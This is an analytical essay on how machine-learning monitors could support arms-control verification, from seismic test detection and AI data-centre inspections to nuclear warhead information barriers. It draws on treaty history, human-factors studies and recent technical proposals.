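An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, whereas a covert one is exposed the first time it fails to stay hidden. The inspecting state can therefore check a random sample of what the host does. If it checks each AI job with probability *q* and the host runs *k* forbidden jobs, the chance of checking at least one of them is

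1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A 1 per cent random sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden job if there are ten, 63 per cent if there are 100 and 95 per cent if there are 300. Small violations will usually escape. Cankaya accepts this because he wants a system in which evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. His argument is weaker where a single violation matters a great deal, as one nuclear test might.

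Cankaya concedes another weakness. When a check fails, nothing in the result shows whether the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or the software misjudged an unusual case. Let *a* be the chance that other governments accept a detected violation as cheating. The condition for deterrence becomes

*p* × *a* × *C* > *G*

Suppose that cheating has a 60 per cent chance of being detected and that a state would lose twice as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating. Its expected loss is then 1.2 times the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the state can pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 0.6 times the gain and cheating becomes worthwhile.

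Treating every fault as a breach is no better. Cankaya expects an agreement run that way to collapse under false positives, and he cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Strictness also undermines deterrence itself. If an honest state faces a chance *f* of punishment for something it didn't do, cheating adds only

(*p* − *f*) × *C*

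to its expected costs. In the same example, with *f* at 20 per cent, that is 0.8 times the gain, so cheating pays again. A state that will probably be accused anyway has less reason to behave.

Cankaya suggests that both sides test the system to learn which faults it normally produces, then agree on a limit for them. Suppose the tests show an average of two unexplained faults a month, and the states agree to investigate only if there are more than six in a month. If faults occur independently, an honest host would exceed the limit by chance about once in 18 years. A cheater could hide a few violations a month among the faults without exceeding the limit, so the states would have to set the limit below the number of violations that would matter.

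The 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons is a small precedent from arms control. It allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers could not predict a weapon's yield exactly. van der Vink and Paine report that people called this the "whoops" clause.

### People who check the machine

Most proposals have people review the monitor's output before a government acts on it. Psychologists at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, have studied how well this works, partly with nuclear safeguards in mind.

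Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, ran five experiments on people recruited online. Each person looked at 120 images of letters on a cloudy background and decided whether one of them was a perfect T among shapes that were slightly off. In four of the experiments a simulated model drew a box around what it took to be the T. The researchers wrote the model's mistakes themselves, so they could control how often it drew a box around the wrong letter or overlooked a T. These are some of the results from the experiment that varied the model's accuracy, with the unaided group for comparison:

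| Model's accuracy | People's overall accuracy | False alarms that people corrected | Missed targets that people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | – | 74% of all targets |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

People did better overall with the model's help but worse on the cases it missed. People working alone found about three quarters of the targets, while people using a 90 per cent accurate model found only about half of those it missed. Checking a box takes a glance, but checking an unmarked image means searching all of it. Later experiments used online workers without a record of high-quality work, who did much worse and typically found between a fifth and a half of the missed targets.

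Telling people to watch for targets that the model had missed made no significant difference to how many they found. They found more when told that images without a target mattered most, apparently because this made them search the unmarked images. An inspectorate could copy this by having staff review a sample of unflagged footage as a separate task.

The participants were paid two dollars each and were not inspectors, so the percentages themselves probably don't transfer. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues come closer to safeguards work in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, where they asked people to find cooling towers of the kind used at many nuclear plants in real photographs, with simulated help that was right 80 per cent of the time. Novices did worse with wrong suggestions than with no help. A small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel experts did better with correct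 suggestions and no worse with wrong ones. That is encouraging, though Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices with unfamiliar equipment.

One recommendation is to set models to raise more false alarms so that they miss less, because people easily dismiss a false detection but rarely notice a missed one. This makes sense inside an agency, where a colleague can dismiss a false alarm before anyone else hears about it. Between rivals, it makes sense only while the review is private. If each flag went straight to the other government, the same setting would produce a stream of accusations.

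A very rare violation is even harder for reviewers to catch. In *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, Speed, Wooy and colleagues (2018) gave 58 people 1,000 images each and varied how many contained a target. In the group where only the last image contained one, 1 of 14 people found it. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as about a third, which would still be poor. People had learned to answer "no target". *Characterizing Human Performance*, a later presentation by Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), lists treaty inspectors among those who face this problem. The team then tried videos of a simulated guarded site, but only 12 people took part and the attacks were too easy to spot, so the finding still rests mainly on images of letters.

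Reviewers cannot be relied on to pick out the real alarms when a monitor raises 100 false ones for each. If the monitor flags 95 per cent of violations but reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the real alarms, together they catch only about 48 per cent. One remedy is to mix staged violations into the alarms without telling reviewers which they are. This would make violations seem less rare to reviewers and show how many they miss. The host would have to know about the staged cases in advance, or at least be able to check afterwards that they were staged.

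### Asking before accusing

Rival states have long had ways to raise suspicions privately. In 1972 Washington and Moscow set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials discussed compliance in confidence. The following year American analysts saw the Soviet Union building unfamiliar silos, which would have broken the agreed limits if they were for missiles. Moscow said they were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually confirmed it. The two sides had time to settle the matter because neither had announced a violation.

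If the test-ban treaty entered into force, a state that received a request for clarification would have 48 hours to answer, and an on-site inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. In 1997 a White House official told Smith that the Kara Sea dispute was an argument for the treaty. Consultations might well have prevented the public quarrel if Washington had used them before protesting and nobody had leaked the suspicion to a newspaper.

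For a machine-learning monitor, the states could agree on steps like these:

1. When the monitor raises an alarm, both sides save the raw measurements, the exact version of the model, the cut-off and the score.
2. Each side runs that version again on the same measurements. If the results differ, they look for a fault or for tampering.
3. If the results match, analysts look for evidence from other instruments and list any data they exclude, with reasons.
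4. The inspecting state asks the host for an explanation, with a deadline.
5. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the host discloses more in agreed stages, ending with a visit.
6. A joint commission records the outcome and sends it to everyone who received the original alarm.

Step 3 does most of the work, because independent evidence quickly changes the odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (*d* / *f*)

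In the opening example, the odds of a test start at 1 to 10,000, and the alarm raises them 95-fold, to only about 1 to 105. If a second check of the same quality also indicates a test, the probability rises to about 47 per cent, and a third raises it to 99 per cent. This works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is probably true of a seismic station and a radiation detector but probably not of models trained on the same recordings. In August 1997, American analysts in effect treated activity at the test site as strong evidence of a test, when it was very weak evidence.

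A shared record would also have exposed the mistakes of August 1997 quickly, because anyone comparing the alert with the data behind it would have seen the wrong coordinates and the missing stations. When the measurements are secret, the host can keep them and give the inspecting state only a digital fingerprint of each record, as Cankaya proposes for AI data centres. The host cannot then alter a record without changing its fingerprint. If the host can't produce a matching record when challenged, Cankaya would count that as an outright failure, while a rerun that gives a different result would only trigger an investigation. The distinction is useful because lost records are much easier to avoid than computing errors.

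A model that mistook an earthquake for a test will make the same mistake if it is rerun on the same recording. Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to examine old records with newer software, so that a cheater has to worry about methods nobody has invented yet. The host would worry that a better model will raise suspicions about conduct an earlier one had cleared. The states could let newer models trigger questions about old records but not formal findings.

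The strongest objection to asking the host first is that the delay helps a guilty host. Radioactive gas disperses, and a host warned of an inspection can move equipment or rehearse an explanation. Short deadlines limit this, as do records the host committed to before it knew which ones the inspecting state would choose to check. The delay matters more for underground tests, because some of the best evidence exists only at the site.

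Some alarms may never be traced to either a technical error or malice, though Cankaya asks for a procedure that always reaches one of those findings. The Vela flash has no agreed explanation after 47 years, the CIA's reviewers never called the Kara Sea event an earthquake, and the June 2020 event at Lop Nur was too weak for anyone to identify from the network's data. States should decide in advance how to count unresolved alarms. A host would want them to lapse, while an inspecting state would want them to add up. The two could count each one against the fault budget and allow extra sensors near the site once the budget runs out, without either side having to admit or prove anything.

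## Who holds the data and who decides what it means

Seismologists outside the US government could correct its claims about the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake because they had their own recordings. The nuclear test-ban treaty would give every member state the same advantage. Its rules, printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), divide the work so that no single government controls every step from the first signal to the final judgment.

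### How the test-ban network splits the work

A state that hosts a monitoring station owns and operates it, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna pays most of the costs. The 50 main seismic stations send their data continuously, and another 120 send theirs on request from the data centre.

| Job | Who does it | What other states can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | The host state | The organisation's staff may examine the equipment and communication links |
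| Store the data | The data centre in Vienna | Any member can obtain everything, raw or processed |
| List the events | The centre's software and analysts, using criteria that member states approve | Any member can ask for the techniques |
| Judge what an event was | Each state for itself | Only the evidence a state offers when it asks for an inspection |

Many states run national data centres to study events that worry them, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice*. A state can also have the centre in Vienna filter events by criteria the state chooses, or install its own software there. The data are free, but according to a CTBTO statement only signatories can have them, which excludes India, Pakistan and North Korea.

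Negotiators disagreed about the last row of the table. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the treaty, reports that some non-aligned countries wanted the centre to announce violations explicitly. Most delegations disagreed, because deciding whether a state has broken a treaty takes political judgement.

The United States wanted the centre only to process, compress and forward the data, and argued that anything more would usurp the role of states. But very few countries could analyse so much data regularly, and other delegations complained that the American plan would shut most members out of decisions. Ralph Alewine, an American expert, led the discussions on this question and presented the option closest to his government's position as the cheapest, although it was the most expensive for any state that wanted to take a full part and cheapest only for the organisation. Germany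 was the first Western ally to oppose Washington openly. In May 1996 the negotiators settled on a centre that screens events by agreed criteria, filters them by any state's own criteria on request, and offers some extra technical help.

A centre that only forwards raw data favours the countries with the best analysts, but one that announces verdicts takes the decision away from the states themselves.

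### What "explosion, 97%" would mean

The centre already reports a score for how well each event fits the agreed criteria for a natural or non-nuclear cause. It screens out the events that fit, but it never labels any event a nuclear test.

A bulletin entry with a model's label of "explosion, 97%" would be much closer to an accusation, although an explosion isn't necessarily a violation. Mines and quarries blast rock legally, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that the usual seismic methods could not distinguish some of these blasts from a secret nuclear test.

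The percentage also hides an assumption about how common explosions are. Suppose that developers train the model on equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions. If the model is well calibrated, an output of 97 per cent means that the recording favours an explosion by

0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32 to 1

Each government has to combine the monitor's result with its own estimate of how likely an explosion was beforehand. Given the same alarm, the chance that the event was an explosion is about 25 per cent for a government that expects one event in 100 to be an explosion, and 0.3 per cent for one that expects one in 10,000.

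The centre could publish the factor of 32 and leave the rest to governments, in keeping with the treaty's division of labour. It would also have to publish the mix of earthquakes and explosions in the training data, because nobody can calculate the factor without it.

### When the host withholds the data

All of this depends on the host continuing to supply data, and hosts have often found reasons to stop.

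In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a few seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The stations were very sensitive. In one recording, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the signal from a 10-tonne chemical explosion 255 kilometres away is clear even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

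The Soviet side insisted that the Americans switch off their seismic instruments in Kazakhstan during nuclear tests. This had no practical effect until Moscow ended its pause in testing in February 1987. The stations provided valuable data on how well seismic waves travelled through Kazakh rock, but they could not record the explosions that a test limit would restrict. A model trained on their data would have had many examples of harmless events but none of nuclear tests.

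Missile tests led to a longer dispute. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration to its engineers. The other side's listening posts pick up these signals, called *telemetry*, and analysts can use them to estimate how much the missile carries and how many warheads it releases. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, relied heavily on such intelligence. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but according to Morić and Korda both countries observed it until 1986.

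SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted a great deal, and the Reagan administration accused it of a violation. The rule was very hard to enforce because Washington could not prove that a particular measurement was necessary without telling Moscow which measurements it relied on, and so revealing what its listening posts could pick up.

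The 1991 START I treaty banned most encryption of missile flight-test data and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests, together with the information needed to interpret them. An agreement on machine-learning monitors would need a similar rule, because a host could hand over every power reading from a data centre and still reveal very little if it didn't say which machines the readings came from.

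In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two days later, two Russian radioactivity stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data to Vienna, and two more followed within days. The operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, a legally defensible position because the test-ban treaty was not in force.

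The timing was suspicious, but it does not prove that Russia shut the stations down deliberately. If each station failed independently on one day in 20, all four would be down on a given day about once in 160,000 days. But stations in one country don't fail independently, because they may share a network or an operator. Russia also had a possible motive unrelated to nuclear testing. The network's filters could have revealed what had exploded, and American officials believed it was a nuclear-powered missile, which the test ban does not forbid.

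Even if the treaty had been in force, it would not have solved this quickly, because it allows temporary replacements for a broken station only if the states directly affected agree. A monitor therefore needs an agreed rule for missing data. A host could hide an event by unplugging a station if the software treated missing data as normal, but treating it as suspicious would make every power cut trigger an alarm. States could instead agree on a limit for outages, with a right to ask for nearby stations' data whenever the host exceeds it.

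After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, Russia and the United States stopped exchanging the regular declarations and notifications on nuclear arsenals that the treaty required. Morić and Korda noted in 2025 that both countries were still announcing ballistic missile launches to each other under a separate 1988 agreement. A model can still count bombers in satellite images, but the inspecting state no longer has a current declaration to compare the count with. If the model finds 40 aircraft at a base, an analyst can't tell whether there should be 38.

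### The quarrel over the IAEA's judgement

From 2012 to 2014, Russia and some other countries objected to the way the IAEA was deciding how closely to inspect each state. This is the closest precedent for states rejecting an opaque evaluator, although it did not involve machine learning.

The agency had long followed written criteria for each type of nuclear facility. Inspectors checked fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium monthly, spent fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. The criteria also set the target chance of detecting a diversion at 90, 50 or 20 per cent. Any government could read these rules and see that they applied to its neighbours too. But inspectors who followed them had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

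Under the IAEA's replacement, the *state-level concept*, staff assess a country as a whole. They combine the country's own reports with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and sometimes intelligence from other governments, which the agency calls third-party information. They also weigh six factors, including the country's nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. They use all this to write an inspection plan for the country and judge whether it is meeting its obligations.

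Rockwood, who was responsible for the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA until 2013, traces the quarrel in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The agency had used the concept for years when Russia began to challenge it in 2012. Some states feared that it would lead to political judgements, and others suspected that the secretariat was making decisions behind closed doors. The agency responded in 2013 with an 11-page report, which raised more questions. After months of consultation, it published a much longer answer, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, in August 2014.

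In this document, the agency defends its procedure in some detail:

- The six factors are objective, the list is complete, and the staff apply it in the same way to every state.
- Third-party information is a very small part of the total. Countries' own accounting reports alone contain about 700,000 entries a year.
- Staff check such information before using it, and have found some of it not credible. Their first step is always to ask the country concerned.
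- A group of specialists evaluates each country, and several layers of managers and committees review the result.
- The concept gives the agency no new rights and states no new obligations.

This reply explains who checks the evidence and how, but includes no promise to show it to the accused state. In October 2014 the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov made this lack of disclosure his main objection. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised the old criteria as resistant to politics and complained that the new approach required states to trust the secretariat's choice of information. He wanted the IAEA to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections and to defend that information in open debate before its board. He also called two of the six factors subjective, because they depend on the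 secretariat's opinion of how a country has behaved, and a third so vague that it could cover almost anything.

Politics was part of the reason. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, points out that Russia had itself given the IAEA information about other countries. In the early 1990s it reported on South Africa's past weapons work, and in 2002 it supplied evidence against the American claim that Iraq had restarted its programme. Russia's relations with the West were also deteriorating, and its diplomats resented the number of former US government laboratory staff in senior safeguards jobs. Rockwood adds that some states used the debate to attack the agency's right to look for undeclared activities at all.

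But the objection was also reasonable, and Hibbs thought Russia's questions deserved answers. American claims about Iraq's weapons had turned out to be wrong, and a state can't rebut intelligence it has not seen. *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American experts, accepts that the concept made it harder for the secretariat to reach its conclusions. The argument returned after 2018, when Israel published documents it said came from a secret Iranian nuclear archive. An article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Russian foreign policy journal, argues that the resulting dispute exposed the lack of a trusted procedure for third-party information, whether or not the documents were genuine.

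The longer explanation helped produce a resolution that the IAEA's member states adopted by consensus in September 2014. It required the agency to consult each country closely on its plan and agree practical arrangements with it. Berdennikov called this a serious improvement, though he still considered the framework incomplete. States accepted more once they had a say in how the evaluator worked, but they kept asking to see the evidence.

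The comparison with machine learning is imperfect, because the IAEA kept its sources secret but its staff could explain their reasoning in ordinary language. When a neural network reads open seismic data, a rival can see every input but not why the network reached its answer. The worst case for a host would be a network that also used secret intelligence, because the host could challenge neither the evidence nor the reasoning.

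Disclosure also has a drawback that Russia's proposal ignored. Governments would often rather say nothing than reveal their sources, so the IAEA would lose some true reports along with the false ones. Publishing the rule can also help a state evade inspectors, as Iraq did by hiding its work where the published criteria did not lead them to look.

### A model that people can read

*Arms control and EDT*, an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, calls it an open question whether states would accept analysis from opaque algorithms. It reports that most commentators want AI to assist officials rather than replace them. Opacity would still be a problem, because a diplomat who repeats a model's finding will have to explain it to the accused state.

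The simplest solution is a model with few enough numbers to fit in a treaty annex. For seismic events, it might add up two measurements:

score = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> × (strength of P waves relative to S waves) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (depth)

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> is positive and *w*<sub>2</sub> negative, because strong P waves and a shallow source both point to an explosion. An accused state can see how much each term contributed and dispute it, for example by arguing that the depth estimate is wrong because the nearest station was out of order.

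NET-VISA's listings can already be partly explained. Its developers could show how little the unusual location of North Korea's 2013 test counted against listing it. But that kind of breakdown only explains why the software listed an event and doesn't identify what the event was.

Readable models may be less accurate, though a simpler model was among the best on the recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The larger problem is that a readable rule makes clear which measurements a dispute is about but doesn't prevent the dispute, as the two formulas of 1959 showed.

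For a neural network, developers can produce an explanation afterwards. A common method is to hide one short piece of the recording at a time and measure how much the score changes. This produces a map of which seconds affected the score most. Seismologists have used similar maps to study networks that distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An expert will be somewhat reassured if the most important seconds contain the P and S waves. If they contain only background noise, the network has probably learned something irrelevant, such as which station made the recording.

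Such a map shows where the network found its evidence, but not why that evidence pointed to an explosion. Different methods can also give different maps for the same verdict. Computer scientists have found that some methods draw nearly the same map after someone replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones. An accused state could cite these weaknesses, so the maps are better for finding faults in a model before the states adopt it than for defending an accusation afterwards.

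### A finding that anyone can rerun

Being able to test the model may matter more to a rival than understanding it. Members of the test-ban treaty can already obtain the raw data, so any of them could run a saved copy of the model on it to check a reported score of 97 per cent.

That would rule out invented findings and secretly altered data, but not honest mistakes. Any Soviet scientist could have applied the Nevada formula to an explosion in Kazakhstan and got the same wrong yield as the Americans.

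Rerunning the analysis is much more useful if the accused state can change the inputs. The state could leave out each station in turn, or shift an arrival time by the usual measurement error, and see whether the finding still holds. If the score fell from 97 to 40 per cent without one station, the state could argue specifically that the accusation depends on a single station, and other governments could repeat the test. This would have been valuable in 1997, when the American committee's conclusion depended on which stations it had excluded.

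The method has practical limits. Neural networks can give slightly different results on different chips, so the states would need to agree on a tolerance. A host with a copy of the model can also search it for weaknesses, which will worry the inspecting state. And both sides must be able to see the data. States can share earthquake data, but a country won't share detailed measurements of a warhead, and probably not those of its most advanced AI training either.

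### A separate model for each government

Governments do not have to share a model or accept a rival's algorithm if each applies its own model to the same data. Under the test-ban treaty, a state can already have the centre run the state's software automatically on new events, and the output counts as that state's own product.

This arrangement is the easiest for states to accept, but it does the least to settle disputes. Governments with their own national models could repeat the disagreement over Lop Nur more quickly, each citing its own model's percentage.

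Any agreed consequence would also need a rule for combining the models' results. If an inspection required both models to raise an alarm, the host would have a reason to block it by building a model that always reported an earthquake. If one alarm were enough, a hostile rival would have a reason to build a model that constantly raised alarms.

The test-ban treaty avoids this problem by letting other countries decide. A government that wants an inspection has to persuade the executive council, most of whose members will have no dispute with the accused state. Many of those members lack strong analysts of their own, and an explanation matters most to them. A readable model in the official bulletin, with the data and software available for anyone to rerun, would probably serve them best. More powerful national models could search for events the official one had missed, but a government that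 relied on such a model would have to support its case with evidence the rest of the council could examine.

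## Whether both sides can trust the same model and device

Governments can't recheck a finding about a nuclear warhead as they can a seismic one, because the warhead's owner won't release the measurements. Inspectors have to rely on the output of a device in the host's building, so both governments have to trust the device.

The inspecting state has to authenticate the device to make sure it isn't rigged, and the host has to certify that the same device won't leak information or cause accidents. Using two devices would not help, because the host would not admit the inspector's own detector and the inspector would not trust the host's.

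The two checks also conflict. Once a device has been near a warhead, its memory may contain secrets, so the host will probably never let it leave. The inspecting state would therefore have to finish its checks beforehand, because it could not take the device home to look for tampering.

### What a detector would give away

Most arms treaties limit missiles, bombers and launchers, and count warheads only through them. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, point out that future treaties may limit the total number of nuclear weapons. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead.

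Inspectors have used a radiation detector to verify a treaty before. A 1987 US-Soviet treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two looked identical from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons through the closed container. The measurement revealed little else, because both sides already knew how many warheads each missile carried.

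A warhead's design is secret, and a good detector would reveal some of it. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays with energies specific to each isotope. A detector sorts the rays by energy into a spectrum, from which a specialist can work out which isotopes are present and something about the materials around them. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that leaked design information could help other countries build or improve weapons and let an enemy model the host's warheads more precisely.

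According to NORSAR (2012), the simplest information barrier compares the measurement with criteria fixed in advance and shows only "pass" or "fail". Designers can choose the criteria in two main ways.

With the *attribute* method, the device checks for properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. For plutonium, the rule might be

pass if *m* ≥ *m*<sub>0</sub> and (plutonium-240 / plutonium-239) ≤ *r*<sub>0</sub>

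where *m* is the mass of plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium is roughly 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.06, so the states might set *r*<sub>0</sub> at 0.1.

The *template* method compares the object with a reference warhead. It can check much more detail than a few attributes, but only for warheads of the same design as the reference.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If inspectors could choose a new mass limit for every measurement, each answer would halve the range in which the true mass could lie, and after ten answers the range would be 1,024 times narrower. The states therefore have to fix the limits and the number of measurements beforehand.

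The device also has to detect fake warheads. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two kinds. Isotopic fakes have the right shape but use cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium, while geometric fakes have the right material in a useless shape, such as rough slabs. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) call it an open question whether a warhead's radiation is unique enough to rule out imitation. They simulated attempts to fool three proposed systems.

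### Rehearsals between friends

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007 and also rehearsed inspections. In the 2008 and 2009 exercises, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britain played the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon (UK government, 2012), so the exercises could test procedures but not whether equipment would protect a real secret. In 2010 the two countries examined the host's safety and security rules, which the UK-Norway Initiative found essential to developing verification equipment.

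The United States and Britain went further in 2010 and 2011, with both sides playing nuclear-armed states. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the fictional Tachonia and Avalonia negotiated which measuring equipment and seals to use, agreed on how to use them, and then held a visit to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held another exercise, LETTERPRESS, at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

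These countries are on good terms, so none had much reason to fear that its partner would rig the equipment. Rivals have done much less together. In 2000, American laboratories showed a Russian delegation an attribute system with an information barrier, built to persuade the visitors that an inspecting state could check such a system without seeing classified data. But Kowitt and colleagues point out that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

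### Boxes simple enough to check

Building the equipment jointly helps each side watch the other, but neither can see inside a modern chip. Its millions of parts measure around 50 nanometres, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

Random choice among identical units is one way round this. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state supply *n* copies of the instrument and the host destroy all but two of them to check what is inside. If the inspecting state has rigged two copies, the chance that exactly those two survive is

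*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This assumes that a cheat needs both survivors. That is reasonable for a falsified reading, because an honest copy would contradict it. But one rigged copy is enough to leak a secret, and secrets are what the host fears losing. The chance that a single rigged copy survives is 2/*n*, or 20 per cent for ten copies. The inspecting state would have to supply 100 copies to bring it down to 2 per cent.

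Another remedy is to use computers from the 1980s, whose processors are much simpler than modern ones. They still run software, which someone has to check. Kowitt and colleagues got rid of the processor altogether. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre across, which either side can X-ray or take apart. It works as follows:

1. A generator fires short pulses of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later.
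2. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons of one particular energy, which would arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts the arrivals in that window.
3. It also counts arrivals between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium absorbs few neutrons, and blocks everything else.
4. A row of lights shows each count. The inspector divides the first count rate by the second, and the more uranium-235 the object contains, the lower the ratio.

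A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam throughout, so the inspector can compare the object with the reference but cannot deduce the warhead's design from the ratio. Only 15 of the 500 parts carry the raw signal.

In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 and a fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of six standard errors. However, the objects were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the result comes from the two days when the neutron generator was stable. Kowitt and colleagues have not tried the circuit on geometric fakes, and they concede that a cheat could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping.

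Physicists have also designed a check with no electronics in the measurement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make certification and authentication difficult, and try to need them as little as possible. Their detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The host secretly loads each tube in advance with the negative of the reference warhead's signal:

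bubbles loaded = *N*<sub>max</sub> − *N*<sub>reference</sub>

An object identical to the reference adds *N*<sub>reference</sub> bubbles, so every tube reaches about *N*<sub>max</sub> and the inspector sees a blank picture. A different object leaves a pattern. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the method in a laboratory. The method still needs at least one genuine reference warhead.

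### Putting a neural network in the box

A neural network could in principle recognise warheads in general, without a reference for each design. Researchers at Sandia built one that never stores a spectrum. Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, keep a set of running totals:

*a*<sub>*j*</sub> = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub>

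Here *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of gamma rays in energy band *i*, and there are 8,127 bands. Each ray in band *i* adds a fixed amount *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> to each total *j*, and the device then discards the record of that ray. A small neural network uses the final totals to classify the material as weapons-grade or not. The team trained both stages together to classify correctly and to make the spectrum hard to reconstruct from the totals.

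The best version, with 1,024 totals, was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a model given the whole spectrum, so secrecy reduced accuracy by only three percentage points. But an error rate of 14 per cent is far too high for a treaty. The examples were also simulated and contained no random noise, so accuracy on real measurements might be lower.

The evidence on secrecy is encouraging but incomplete. Komkov and colleagues showed analysts spectra reconstructed from the totals, and the analysts could not identify any of them. The team used one standard reconstruction method and had trained the model specifically to make that method fail. A rival with a better method, or a good idea of what warheads look like, might recover more. The team left a rigorous proof of secrecy for future work.

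The network also makes it hard to keep the device simple. Even with only 64 totals, its first stage would need about 520,000 numbers, roughly eight times what a typical home computer of the early 1980s could hold in memory. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, in a separate account of Sandia's work (*Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*), still call the difficulty of building a barrier that inspectors can authenticate the crux of the problem.

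### The Chinese proposal

In 2025 a system from the China Institute of Atomic Energy attracted much more attention. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) quoted the researchers as saying they could not disclose warhead data. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reported that only the training was complete, and that the military and sceptical foreign governments had not yet accepted the system.

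The scientific paper is more modest than the headlines. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, describe a procedure and computer simulations, with no real warhead and no accuracy figure. The procedure is:

1. The host declares its nuclear material, and supervises the inspecting state as it builds computer models from the declaration.
2. Both states simulate the measurements, train the network on them together and seal it.
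3. At the inspection, a neutron source makes uranium in the object undergo fission. The neutrons this releases pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60 per cent of which the host has plugged in a random pattern that it keeps secret.
4. Behind the wall, 1,024 bubble detectors count the neutrons.
5. The inspecting state feeds the counts to the network, which answers 1 for a genuine warhead or 0 for a fake.

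In the simulations, the wall hides the object's shape, as the counts show a round object without it and a scrambled pattern with it. The fakes were fairly crude. In one, the team cut the uranium's enrichment from 96 to 49 per cent, and in another they removed 4 of its 12 kilograms. Both released noticeably fewer neutrons, so simply counting the neutrons might have caught them without a neural network.

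Lyu and colleagues count it as a success if the network accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, since this shows that the network has not learned the secret design. But such pieces are a geometric fake, so a host could present them, keep the real warhead and pass the inspection.

| Kind of fake | Attribute method | Template method | Chinese network |
|---|---|---|---|
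| Wrong isotopes in the right shape | Fails if the isotopes are among the attributes | Fails if the measurement is sensitive to isotopes | Should fail |
| Right material in loose pieces | Passes unless the device also checks the shape | Fails if inspectors measure from enough angles | Passes by design |
| Fake built to match a false reference or declaration | Needs no reference | Passes | May pass |

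The Chinese design was meant to remove the weakness in the bottom row. But its network learns from what the host declares, so a false declaration could mislead it much as a false reference would mislead a template system.

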